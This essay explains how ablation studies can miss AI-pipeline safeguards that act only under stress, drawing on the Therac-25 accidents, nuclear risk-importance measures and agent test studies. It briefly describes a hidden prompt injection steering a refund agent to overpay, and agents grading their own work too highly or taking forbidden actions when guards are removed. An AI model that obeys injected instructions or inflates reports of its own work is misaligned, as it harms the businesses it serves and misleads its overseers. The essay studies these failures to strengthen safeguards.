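# How ablation studies can tell essential parts of an AI decision pipeline from safeguards that act only under stress

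## What an ablation measures, and why a useful safeguard can score zero

An ablation study disables or alters one part of a system and measures the change in its results. Biologists use the word "ablation" for the removal of tissue. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. A speech recognition system's overall score did not show how much any single part contributed, but engineers could find out by removing that part and running the system again. Researchers have since used the method on neural networks and robot controllers, and they now use it on systems that combine language models with ordinary software.

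Many of these newer systems are *decision pipelines*, in which several stages (language models, rules, checks, fallbacks) process an input in turn and produce a decision or action. Some stages do work on every input, while others are there for rare problems. Removing one of these rarely needed stages in an ablation on ordinary test data often leaves the score unchanged. The score alone cannot show whether that stage is useless or is the only protection against a serious failure.

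### A refund agent in five stages

An online shop might let an AI agent answer refund requests. A customer writes that a pair of $80 headphones arrived broken. A language model first classifies the message as a refund request. A retrieval step then finds the passage on damaged goods in the shop's policy documents. A second language model reads the message and the passage and drafts a decision to pay $80. Next, a fixed rule caps the payment at $500. Last, a fallback looks for signs of doubt, such as a draft that contradicts the policy, and sends those cases to an employee. All other payments go out automatically.

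The shop's engineers ablate the retrieval step by switching it off and rerunning the same test requests. Without the retrieved policy, the drafting model gets many decisions wrong. The retrieval step is therefore a *load-bearing component*, a part whose removal worsens results under ordinary conditions. The engineers then restore the retrieval step and remove the cap. The score doesn't change, because no draft in the test set exceeds $500.

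Suppose a customer hides an instruction in the message that makes the model draft a $900 refund for the headphones. This is a *stress condition*, a test condition outside ordinary use, such as shifted data, a failed tool, an attack or a market shock. If the fallback misses the hidden instruction, the shop loses $400 less with the cap than without it. The cap is a *safety reserve*, a part whose removal changes little under ordinary conditions but worsens results under stress. If someone had mistakenly set the cap at $1 million, it would not have reduced the loss, but the ordinary test would have given the same score.

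An ablation result holds only for the comparison that produced it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, asks that everything except the removed part stay fixed. If the prompt or the token budget changes too, the difference in scores reflects all the changes together. "Switched off" also needs a definition. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) points out that switching off a stage of a security gateway also removes the policy for the inputs that stage would have judged. Without the fallback, the refund agent could pay the doubtful cases or refuse them, and the two choices give different scores.

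### The arithmetic of a rarely active part

The cap runs on every request but does something only when a draft exceeds $500. The *activation rate* of a component is the share of test cases in which it does something other than pass its input through. When the cap passes a draft through, the agent pays the same amount with the cap as without it, so the difference in that case is zero. Over all cases, then:

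average effect = activation rate × mean effect when active

Companies that run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, have long dealt with the same dilution. In *Zero to Hero*, Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) describe the usual remedy, which is to estimate the effect among users who triggered the new feature and then multiply it by the triggering rate. At a rate of 5%, this cuts the variance of the estimate roughly twentyfold, because the other 95% of users add noise but no effect. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) treats an observation as a trigger when the two versions produce different outputs, which is nearly the same as activation.

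The formula also implies that if every case scores between 0 and 1, a mechanism that fires in a share *p* of cases can shift the average by at most *p*, as Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) note in *MedicalHarness*. They studied agent harnesses, the software that controls the loop between a model and its environment, on medical tasks. In their runs, the guards against endless loops never intervened, so removing them could not have changed any score by preventing an intervention. The step that summarizes old turns fired in 2 to 5% of episodes, so removing it could have moved the average by at most five points out of a hundred, however good the summaries were.

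All this assumes that a component has no influence on cases in which it stays inactive, which is not always true. The planning mechanism that Wang and colleagues tested shows the model its current plan on every turn, so its activation rate is close to 100%. Similarly, if the drafting model's prompt in the refund agent included a line about the cap, deleting that line along with the rule might change every draft.

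Suppose the cap activates on 0.2% of requests and the test contains 500 requests drawn at random. The engineers should expect one activation, but the chance of none is 0.998 to the power 500, or about 37%, and in that case the cap cannot affect the result. They would need about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of at least one activation, and a single activation is still a poor basis for an estimate.

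The mix of traffic matters as well:

effect on mixed traffic = share of ordinary cases × effect on ordinary cases + share of stressed cases × effect on stressed cases

Invented figures for the cap show how lopsided this sum can be. The effect here is money saved per request.

| Requests | Share of traffic | Activation rate | Mean saving when active | Average saving per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
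| Ordinary | 99.6% | 0.1% | $20 | $0.02 |
| Stressed | 0.4% | 25% | $400 | $100 |
| All | 100% | 0.2% | about $210 | $0.42 |

On a test set of ordinary requests, the cap would save two cents per request. On real traffic it saves an average of 42 cents, 40 of which come from the one request in 250 that is stressed. A random sample of 500 requests has about a 13% chance of containing no stressed requests. The engineers can avoid this problem by building a set of stressed requests and measuring the $100 saving per request directly. But to estimate the saving on real traffic, they also need to know how common stressed requests are, and for attacks that number is usually a guess. If the true share is 0.8% rather than 0.4%, the average saving nearly doubles to 82 cents.

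### Seven reasons for a measured zero

When an ablation finds no difference, at least seven explanations are open:

1. The component never activated: no draft in the test exceeded the cap.
2. The component acted but could not change the outcome: the fallback sent a case to an employee, who approved the payment the agent had drafted.
3. Another component covered for it: with the cap gone, the fallback caught the same oversized drafts.
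4. Its benefits and harms cancelled: the cap stopped one excessive refund and cut one legitimate refund on an expensive camera.
5. The metric does not record what the component protects: the test checked whether the agent rightly approved or refused, and ignored the amount.
6. The test was too small: the cap helped, but by less than the noise in the score.
7. The component is of no use: it improves no result under any condition the shop is likely to meet.

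The score looks the same in all seven cases, but the only clear reason to delete the part is that it is useless. Most of the other explanations have occurred in practice.

Inactivity is the easiest reason for a zero score to check, provided someone kept a log. Jarmak describes a benchmark task that seemed ideal for testing a tool, but the agent worked through 41 turns without calling it. Both arms of the comparison had in effect received the same treatment, so the task was excluded from the analysis. Logging is harder once the component is removed, because a missing safeguard leaves no record of when it would have acted. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) proposes an ablation protocol for a coding agent's memory system that records these "would-have-fired" cases while the component is off. Without a count of such cases, two weeks without problems can't show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

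A component can also activate without affecting the decision. In three consecutive sessions of Helwig's project, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed, even though the memory system had given the model the relevant design documents each time. An ablation on those sessions would probably have found no benefit from supplying the documents. The problem was how the model used them, so the project later added a mandatory inventory check and an explicit warning not to rebuild.

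An ablation can hide a very large effect when another component covers for the one removed. *NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that detects attacks in network traffic and reports its F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Removing the agent's knowledge base of attack patterns lowered F1 by 5.39 points when trained classifiers were available and by 68.94 points when they were not. Removing one component at a time from the full system reveals only the smaller drop, so measuring the larger one requires testing components in combination.

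The language model itself can also do the work of a removed layer. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses new connections to a power grid. One of its layers forces questions about maximum capacity to go to a dedicated search tool. When the researchers removed the layer, both models they tried still sent the questions to the right tool, and a scan of the answers found no unsupported numbers. The paper concludes that this does not establish robustness in the worst case. That seems right, because a different model or a hostile rewording of the questions could make the layer necessary.

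Only case-by-case results show whether rescues and regressions cancel out. Jarmak cites a study by Tank and Nama that compared agents with and without "skills", written procedures for recurring office tasks, across nearly 6,000 runs. The best skills outperformed the others mainly because they caused fewer regressions, which are tasks that the agent could do without the skill but failed with it. This wasn't visible in the net change in success rate. A safeguard that caused as many regressions as rescues would have a net effect of zero, but an engineer who could see the individual cases might be able to keep the rescues and fix the regressions.

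The choice of metric can also hide a component's value. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five agent designs in a simulated town, from a bare language model to the full system, and scored how well each agent's actions fitted its surroundings. On routine days, all five scored within 0.024 of each other. Most actions were trivially correct, such as sleeping at home at six in the morning, and the researchers call the result "evidence about the metric, not the mechanism". They also tested 100 harder queries with an unstated need behind the question, such as whether a person is free to talk when the user asks only where she is. On these, the full system covered 0.07 more of the needs than a version without its step for inferring intent, a difference far outside chance. The experiments ran mainly on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current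 models, but the point about the metric doesn't depend on that size.

A safeguard can also score poorly because the metric doesn't measure what the safeguard improves. *NORA* (2026), an ablation of a research agent for geographic data, found that the control hooks around the agent mostly made it more reliable across sessions and its work easier to audit. They did less for the quality of any single session, which is what most benchmarks measure. One hook separates the part of the agent that produces work from the part that grades it. With that hook disabled, the agent generally gave itself higher marks than outside reviewers did, so an engineer who trusted those marks could have mistaken the loss of the safeguard for an improvement.

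Small samples make all of these problems worse. An agent that decides 90% of cases correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on a 500-case test. A cap that activates on 0.2% of requests can add at most 0.2 points, far less than that error. A component can be judged useless only after the other six explanations have been ruled out, and that judgment applies only to the conditions tested.

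### Removing a part is not the same as never building it

Removing a part from a finished system doesn't show how a system built without that part would perform. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) provides an example, although in neural networks of under a billion parameters rather than in pipelines. In one of the models it tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 6 layers use standard attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate words to each other, and 18 use a linear variant that takes less computation. With the 18 linear layers switched off, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell from 48.9% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. Yet a language model doesn't need linear layers, since the study's control, Qwen2.5-0.5B, works with standard attention throughout.

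The finished network had learned to depend on layers that another network does without. Much of the damage came from how many layers were removed, since switching off 18 at random left an average accuracy of 19.9% over five benchmarks, close to the 20.2% left by switching off the linear ones.

Engineers adapt a pipeline to its parts in a similar way. Because the refund agent has a cap, its designers may never have told the drafting model to keep amounts reasonable, and removing the cap would expose that gap. A team that had never had a cap would probably have put a limit in the prompt or made the fallback stricter, and its agent might do nearly as well under attack. So the ablation estimates what happens if the cap fails or someone deletes it to simplify the code. To find out whether the shop needed a cap in the first place, the team would have to build and tune an agent without one.

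## Standby safeguards in a radiotherapy machine and in nuclear plants

In 1982 AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that lacked some of the safeguards of its predecessor, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanisms that stop the beam from turning on when the machine is in an unsafe state. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. Drawing on court papers, letters and regulators' files, Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that one of the software faults behind the accidents also existed in the Therac-20, where it had injured nobody.

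### A fault that only blew fuses

Both machines treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. On the Therac-25, a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The operator typed the mode and energy at a terminal, and the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator corrected the mode within those eight seconds, the turntable could end up in position for the new mode while the beam settings were still those of the old one. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch.

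In March 1986 an experienced operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The patient was due to receive 180 rads (units of absorbed radiation). According to later simulations, he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error, so the center put it back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the fault depended on the speed of editing. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

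The center had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first of these accidents. That record is limited evidence of safety, because even if each patient counts as an independent trial, 500 patients without an overdose only rule out a risk above about 0.6% per patient, at 95% confidence.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, heard about the Tyler fault and looked for it on the center's Therac-20, whose software shared some routines with the Therac-25's. The machine's fuses and breakers had been tripping ever since the center acquired it. They might trip three times a week when a new class of students started, and then not for months. Borger found that new students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses, and that the same bug was responsible. The bug was only a nuisance on the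 Therac-20 because the machine's protective circuits worked independently of the software and kept the beam off.

Those circuits were a safety reserve, and how often they activated depended on who was at the keyboard. An engineer who compared the machine with and without them during a month when they rarely activated would probably have found no difference. When the circuits did act, the staff saw a machine that kept shutting down, which looked more like a defect than a working safeguard. A safeguard can make its own value hard to see in this way, because it prevents the injuries that would lead someone to look for the fault. The blown fuses were evidence of near misses, but nobody recognized this until people had died on another machine.

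The same effect makes a good service record misleading when engineers reuse software, because years of use behind an interlock test the software and the interlock together. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded software errors, partly on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it in the field, had reduced them. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software is safe in a new system because people have used it a lot in an old one.

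### Two machines are not an ablation

Nobody removed the interlocks from a Therac-20 and measured what changed. The Therac-25 lacked them, but it also had a new accelerator design, a higher beam energy and software that controlled more of the machine. The comparison with the Therac-20 also covers only the Tyler fault. The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software error, and Leveson and Turner could not determine which error was involved in the three earliest accidents. It seems safe to conclude that the Therac-20's circuits would have blocked the Tyler overdoses, but it is unknown how many of the six accidents they would have prevented.

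The accidents also had several causes. The screen in Tyler showed only "Malfunction 54", which the machine's documentation did not usefully explain. The operator had seen many harmless pauses and could resume treatment with a single key, as she did with the first patient. The chambers that measured the dose became saturated and indicated an underdose. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken. According to the physicist, AECL said it knew of no other overdoses, although a patient in Georgia had sued months before. A clearer alarm or a prompt warning to hospitals might have saved lives even with the same software and hardware.

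An earlier accident shows how *fault injection*, deliberately causing errors in a test to see how a system responds, can mislead. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, so they wired in the error conditions they suspected. This exposed a weakness in the switches that report the turntable's position. AECL fixed it and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more probable cause of the overdose. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine was at fault, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as a reason. The test had shown how the machine responded to one kind of error, but not how often that error occurred or whether it had caused the Hamilton overdose.

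The Yakima accident of January 1987 involved a software safeguard that sometimes switched off without anyone knowing. Before each treatment, the program was supposed to check the position of the collimator, the part that shapes the beam, but it did so only if a certain variable was not zero. The program added one to that variable on every pass through its set-up routine. Because the variable could not hold a number above 255, it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment with the turntable out of place, and a patient who was due 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. An engineer testing the check on single passes would have seen it work 255 times out of 256.

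AECL's eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software does. The conclusions quoted in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* call for ten hardware changes, the most significant of which were interlocks. A clinic in Vancouver had earlier added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant, though the other users disagreed. Any standby safeguard is redundant while everything else works, so its redundancy was not a reason to leave it out.

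### Two measures for equipment that stands idle

Nuclear plants contain many pumps, valves and generators that stand idle until something goes wrong. Because operators can't remove a backup pump and wait for an accident to learn how much it matters, they use a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that lists the possible accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur. The risk is usually a frequency, such as the expected number of core damage events per year. Two measures rank each component by its role in the model.

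*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the present risk that involves a component's failure. *Risk achievement worth* is the risk with the component absent divided by the present risk. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk achievement worth as a way to find the features that matter most for keeping risk at its present level. They paired it with a measure of how much improving a feature could reduce the risk, which gives much the same information as Fussell-Vesely importance.

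Both measures follow from three quantities. Let *a* be the frequency of events that only this component can stop, *p* the probability that it fails to stop one, and *b* the frequency of accidents from all other causes. Then:

present risk = *a* × *p* + *b*

Fussell-Vesely importance = *a* × *p* / (*a* × *p* + *b*)

risk achievement worth = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* × *p* + *b*)

If engineers make the component more reliable, *p* falls. Its Fussell-Vesely importance then falls towards zero, because its failures make up less of the risk. Its risk achievement worth rises slightly, because the plant still depends on it just as much. A reliable safeguard therefore has a low Fussell-Vesely importance but can have a high risk achievement worth. Risk achievement worth is closer to an ablation, since it is the result an ablation would give if the test included every condition, however rare, in its true proportion.

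US regulation uses these measures to determine how much care idle equipment needs. The rule is 10 CFR 50.69, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 2004. It lets a plant relax certain testing, inspection and quality requirements for equipment of low safety significance. The rule sorts equipment into four classes, according to whether it counts as "safety-related" under the older regulations and whether it performs a safety-significant function. It requires a peer-reviewed risk assessment and a panel of experts but sets no numerical thresholds.

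The numbers come from NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association whose 2005 guideline NEI 00-04 describes how to do the sorting. A component becomes a candidate for the significant category if it meets any one of three criteria:

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over all the ways it can fail, exceeds 0.005.
- Its risk achievement worth exceeds 2 for at least one way of failing.
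- The risk achievement worth of a *common-cause failure* that includes it exceeds 20. In such a failure, several components fail for one shared reason.

In Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006), the NRC accepted this method for trial use, with some clarifications.

Either measure can qualify a component by itself because each one catches equipment that the other misses. A pump that often fails to start contributes to the risk, so it has a high Fussell-Vesely importance even if the plant could manage without it. A valve that almost never fails contributes little, but that may be only because it is so reliable, and relaxed maintenance could make it less reliable. By the formulas above, the thresholds of 0.005 and 2 coincide for a component that fails about once in 200 demands. Components that fail more often reach the Fussell-Vesely threshold first, and more reliable ones reach the threshold of 2 first,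 so a plant that used only Fussell-Vesely importance would tend to overlook its most reliable safeguards.

NEI's worked example shows why common-cause failures need their own criterion. Losing valve A multiplies the risk by at most 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2. Losing A together with either valve B or valve C multiplies it by about 5, and losing all three multiplies it by 54. Valve A qualifies through the factor of 54, and also through its Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.011. A *leave-one-out ablation*, which removes one component at a time from the full system, would have produced only the 1.7. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with the network-attack detector in the previous section, whose knowledge base looked minor until the classifiers were removed too.

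A component that misses all three thresholds does not automatically count as unimportant. The analysts rerun the model with human errors and common-cause failures set to high and then to low values, to see whether an assumption hid the component's role. They also look at fires, earthquakes and shutdown periods, and the expert panel reviews the result. If safety-related equipment still ranks low, the analyst has to write down why, for example because it has many backups or because the plant rarely needs it. This resembles working through the possible reasons why an ablation measured zero effect. Even then, according to the NRC's guide, the rule does not allow the equipment to lose its function or be removed from the plant.

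### The same arithmetic for a guard in a pipeline

Consider an AI decision pipeline with a main check and, behind it, a guard. Dangerous cases get past the main check in 1 of every 100,000 decisions. The guard misses 1 in 10,000 of those. Other causes, which the guard can't affect, lead to harm in 1 of every 1,000,000 decisions. The figures are invented, and they are easiest to compare per billion decisions:

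| State of the guard | Harm the guard could have stopped | Harm from other causes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| As it is | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Absent | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The guard's Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.001. Its risk achievement worth is 11,000 / 1,001, or about 11. It falls well short of the 0.005 threshold but easily clears the threshold of 2, so under NEI's criteria it would be a candidate for the significant category. Both numbers are useful to the team that runs the pipeline. The low one means that improving the guard further would achieve almost nothing, and the high one means that removing it would multiply the harm by eleven. (Neither includes what the guard costs to keep.)

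An ordinary ablation would probably miss the guard's effect, since a test of 10,000 random decisions has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous case that reaches the guard. Risk achievement worth can be estimated without knowing the guard's miss rate precisely. If the guard missed 1 in 100 dangerous cases instead of 1 in 10,000, its risk achievement worth would fall only from 11 to 10, while its Fussell-Vesely importance would rise from 0.001 to 0.09.

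The thresholds are partly a matter of convention, as the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (ACRS, 2000). In some of the applications it described, a component ranked high only if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if either measure was extreme (above 0.1 or 100, respectively). The guard would not rank high under that rule. The committee added that nobody knew how such choices related to the frequency of core damage. A team that borrows the threshold of 2 for an AI pipeline should therefore treat it as a starting point for discussion.

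### Missing frequencies and shared causes

The larger difficulty is that both measures need a model of how often things go wrong, and AI pipelines seldom have one. The guard's risk achievement worth of 11 assumes 1 dangerous case in 100,000 decisions. At 1 in 10,000 it would be about 100, and at 1 in 10 million it would be 1.1. When the dangerous cases are attacks, their frequency is usually a guess, as it was for the refund agent, and it can change with a new version of the language model.

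A precise-looking probability with no support can be worse than no estimate. AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for that figure in the report. With a probability that low, a hardware interlock against the wrong mode would have looked almost worthless on either measure.

A rough estimate may still be enough for a decision. In the pipeline example, the guard exceeds the threshold of 2 if dangerous cases reach it more often than all other causes combined produce harm. The team may be able to judge whether that is likely without knowing the frequency to within a factor of ten. But a guard's score also depends on the rest of the system. If other causes produced harm in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, the same guard would have a risk achievement worth of only 1.1, although it would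 prevent as many incidents as before. NEI's guideline addresses a related problem. When an exaggerated estimate of flood risk dominates the total, the analysts also calculate the measures without it, so that it doesn't hide the importance of components unrelated to floods. For a pipeline, I would report the number of incidents prevented alongside the ratio.

 

Shared causes of failure are the other weak point. The calculation assumes that the guard misses 1 in 10,000 of the cases that get past the main check. In practice, a team would probably measure the miss rate on a general collection of dangerous cases and assume that it also applies to the cases the main check missed. That assumption is reasonable only if the two parts fail independently. If both rely on the same language model, a message that gets past one may well get past the other. If the guard actually misses 1 in 10 of the cases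 that get past the main check, the present risk is about 2,000 incidents per billion decisions, twice what the team believes. The guard's risk achievement worth falls to 5.5 and its Fussell-Vesely importance rises to 0.5, which would make improving the guard the most urgent job in the pipeline.

Nuclear models include common-cause failures among similar components, such as the three valves, but according to the NRC's guide, they typically leave out failures that cut across different systems. Plants rely on monitoring and repair programs to catch those. Software makes links between systems easy to create. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain in use. In an AI pipeline, a team can look for shared causes by saving the dangerous cases the main check missed and measuring how often the guard also misses them.

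## An ordering agent whose average score hides broken layers

A software team, unlike the operators of a nuclear plant, can break one part of the system on purpose, rerun the tests within seconds and put the part back. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this seven times to an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands. Six of the seven faults lowered the overall pass rate by less than 6 percentage points, even though 25% to 91% of the tests for the broken part failed.

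### A test slice for each layer

The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products and places the order when the customer confirms. A language model conducts the conversation, but much of the code around it follows fixed rules. The authors divided the agent into layers and wrote *slices* for them, groups of test cases that each check one function. There are 23 slices with 238 cases:

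| Layer | Slices and number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding the message | type of utterance 43, menu terms (the "ontology") 21, intent 20 |
| Choosing a tool | routing 0 |
| Planning | escalation 16, splitting a request into sub-goals 11, combined constraints 5 |
| Safety, knowledge and memory | price and product checks 8, allergens 6, knowledge 6, health rules 3, memory 0, personalization 0, reflective recall 0 |
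| Used throughout | defense scan 19, prompt assembly 15, rewriting 15, off-topic gate 11, recommendation rules 11, read-only tools 8, session start 6, language and region 1 |
| Whole agent | older end-to-end tests 13 |

Each layer test calls the layer's code directly, without a language model, and compares the output with the expected answer. One safety test recomputes the price of a cart and passes only if the total is correct to the cent. The tests involve no randomness, so they give the same results on every run. All 225 layer tests take 2.39 seconds in total, while one live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The 13 end-to-end tests run separately.

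The team recorded a baseline in which all 238 cases passed. If a later code change lowers the pass rate of any slice, the test system blocks the change. The tests only detect changes from the baseline, so if it had contained a wrong price, they would have enforced that price. The layer tests also can't check what the model writes. Checking that requires running the whole agent repeatedly with the model switched on, as *AgentAssay* (2026) does.

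### Seven faults, one at a time

The authors then ran a leave-one-out ablation. They replaced one layer at a time with a broken version, reran the tests and scored each slice separately. The changes below are in percentage points, and the case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Fault | Change in the layer's own slice | Change in the overall pass rate | Slices affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
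| Off-topic gate never rejects a request | −36.4 (4 of 11 cases) | −1.7 (4 of 238 cases) | 1 |
| Intent signals are missing | −25.0 (5 of 20) | −4.2 (10 of 238) | 2 |
| Agent never escalates | −50.0 (8 of 16) | −4.6 (11 of 238) | 2 |
| Defense scan allows everything | −63.2 (12 of 19) | −5.0 (12 of 238) | 1 |
| Rewriting step changes nothing | −80.0 (12 of 15) | −5.9 (14 of 238) | 3 |
| Planner finds no sub-goals | −90.9 (10 of 11) | −5.9 (14 of 238) | 2 |
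| Ontology recognizes no menu terms | −95.2 (20 of 21) | −26.5 (63 of 238) | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues use the term *masking* for cases where the overall rate barely changes while the rate for one slice falls sharply. The cause is the same dilution that hid the refund agent's cap. The off-topic gate has 11 of the 238 cases, so even failing all 11 would lower the overall rate by only 4.6 points.

How much masking matters depends on the noise in the score. In this suite, every case passed at the start and nothing is random, so a drop of 1.7 points means exactly four new failures. A team that investigated every failure would find them, though the overall rate doesn't show where to look. With a live model, noise could hide the drop. If an agent passes 90% of 238 live cases, the standard error is about 1.9 points, which is larger than the drop.

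The drop in a slice's score doesn't measure how important the layer is, either. Half of the escalation cases still passed when the agent never escalated, presumably because the right answer in those cases was not to escalate. With more such cases, the slice's score would have fallen less. Engineers also wrote the suite's cases rather than sampling them from real orders. To learn whether the defense scan is essential or a safeguard that acts only under stress, the team would also need to know how often it activates on real traffic.

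### Which results the design guaranteed

The authors wrote each slice to check one layer, so breaking a layer was almost certain to make its slice fail, as they acknowledge. Arithmetic also largely guarantees the masking they present as a discovery when a slice is small. The damage spread little, which is a more informative result. When they ranked the 19 slices that contain cases by how far each one's score fell, the broken layer's own slice came first for five of the seven faults and second for the other two.

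The ontology fault spread much further because later layers depend on the menu terms the ontology recognizes. All six allergen tests failed, although nobody had changed the allergen code. A fault in an essential component can disable a safeguard later in the pipeline, and here the results for the separate slices showed this.

The authors repeated the experiment with Starbucks Singapore's menu to see whether the pattern depended on one menu. All seven matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points. Six of the seven faults affected no other slice, but the ontology fault again spread. This is modest evidence that the pattern holds across menus, because the authors wrote only 16 new cases for the seven layers and had confirmed that each slice would fail under its fault. The overall rate for these cases fell by 6 to 38 points because each slice was a much larger share of the total.

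An earlier version of the experiment showed damage that wasn't real. The authors had reused one running copy of the agent for several test runs, so orders from one run remained in the next, and tests that list a customer's orders failed. As a result, the same slices seemed to do worse under every fault. The authors found the mistake by running the baseline twice with no fault, and they now start a fresh copy for each run.

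They also tried two real bugs from the agent's history. Neither changed any slice's score, because no test covered the affected behavior. The study therefore shows that slices can locate faults in behavior they test, but it does not yet show that they can catch unforeseen bugs.

### Slices with no cases

The routing, memory, personalization and reflective recall slices contain no cases. A poorly written program might give them a pass rate of 100%, since nothing in them failed. The system instead reports them as "uncovered", so a perfect overall score can't hide an untested layer. It also flags two slices that have too few cases to mean much, one with three cases and the other with one.

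The routing gap had already mattered. The agent had sometimes placed orders that customers had not confirmed, so the team tightened the confirmation gate. The agent then began to ignore real confirmations. In about half of the conversations from the affected period, the customer explicitly confirmed but the agent placed no order. The automatic quality signal barely changed, and people found the problem only by reading the transcripts. An "uncovered" label would have shown the team that the layer responsible had no tests, though it would not have caught the bug.

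*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) traces a related failure in the same agent's evaluation. In 100 test conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model used as a judge recorded a suspected bug in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and certain fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. No average had diluted the defects, so the gate's failure to flag them was not a case of masking.

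Reports on other systems can also hide missing tests. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a healthcare platform where one report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. An audit on the same platform stopped running without causing any failure. The platform's operator, who had no formal software training, learned to check her tests by deliberately recreating a failure and seeing whether the right test failed.

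### Can the check refuse anything?

The ordering agent's developers left its safety validator and pricing code intact because they did not want to degrade safety code, even temporarily in a test. As a result, the study doesn't show whether the eight price and product cases would detect a broken validator. Testing a broken copy of the validator seems to carry little risk if that copy never serves a customer.

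Software engineers call the general method *mutation testing*. They make small deliberate changes to a program, called mutants, and measure the share that the tests detect, called the *mutation score*. A mutant might delete a line, replace a stage's answer with a constant or make a tool return an error. The procedure is the same as in an ablation, but the score measures the tests rather than the changed part.

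*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) applied the method to the refusals in a verifier, a program that checks whether published results match the evidence files behind them. Hill had written the verifier, and an outside engineer showed that it accepted false results and wrote a fix. Hill adopted the fix, then deleted the verifier's 112 refusals one at a time. The 114 tests detected 37 of the deletions and missed 75. For any of those 75 refusals, an ablation scored by these tests would have shown no effect, whether or not the refusal was useful.

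Hill also kept 16 tampered sets of evidence to prove that the verifier could refuse. On their own, they exposed only 10 of the 112 deletions, and they could not have exposed more than 16 because each set can expose at most one. A set that breaks two rules exposes none, since the verifier still rejects it under one rule when the refusal for the other is deleted.

Hill next fixed four more flaws and made a tampered set for each. The fixes added seven new refusals, most of them untested, and the score went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. The score on the original 112 refusals did not improve. Hill then wrote one test for each of the 75 missed refusals, which raised the score to 112 of 119, and later work brought it to 143 of 143. Much of that gain was guaranteed, since Hill designed the tests to detect exactly the deletions that the score counts. Even so, the comparison is a good argument for testing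 every refusal in a system, including those that have never caused trouble.

Before Hill wrote those tests, one run had reported detecting all 119 deletions. Two tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything, so the program counted every deletion as detected. Running the tests with no deletion reveals this error, just as a run with no fault revealed the leftover orders in the ordering agent.

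The only system Hill measured was Hill's own. Some of the 75 refusals may also have been unreachable by any input. Deleting refusals also cannot reveal that one is missing. After the verifier had scored 143 of 143, the outside engineer found another set of evidence that it wrongly accepted.

### How common the gap is

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) found a similar weakness in ten systems that divide work among several agents. In one, an agent answers general questions from airline customers and must not change seat bookings. Without that restriction, the agent still answers questions correctly, so the tests will probably pass unless one sends this agent a request to change a seat.

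Across the ten systems, 177 mutants allowed an agent to take a forbidden action. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 56% of them. A suite that tried every forbidden action detected them all, but the scoring method guaranteed that result. The 56% figure may not hold elsewhere, because the ordinary suites were simple stand-ins for the tests developers write and the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model.

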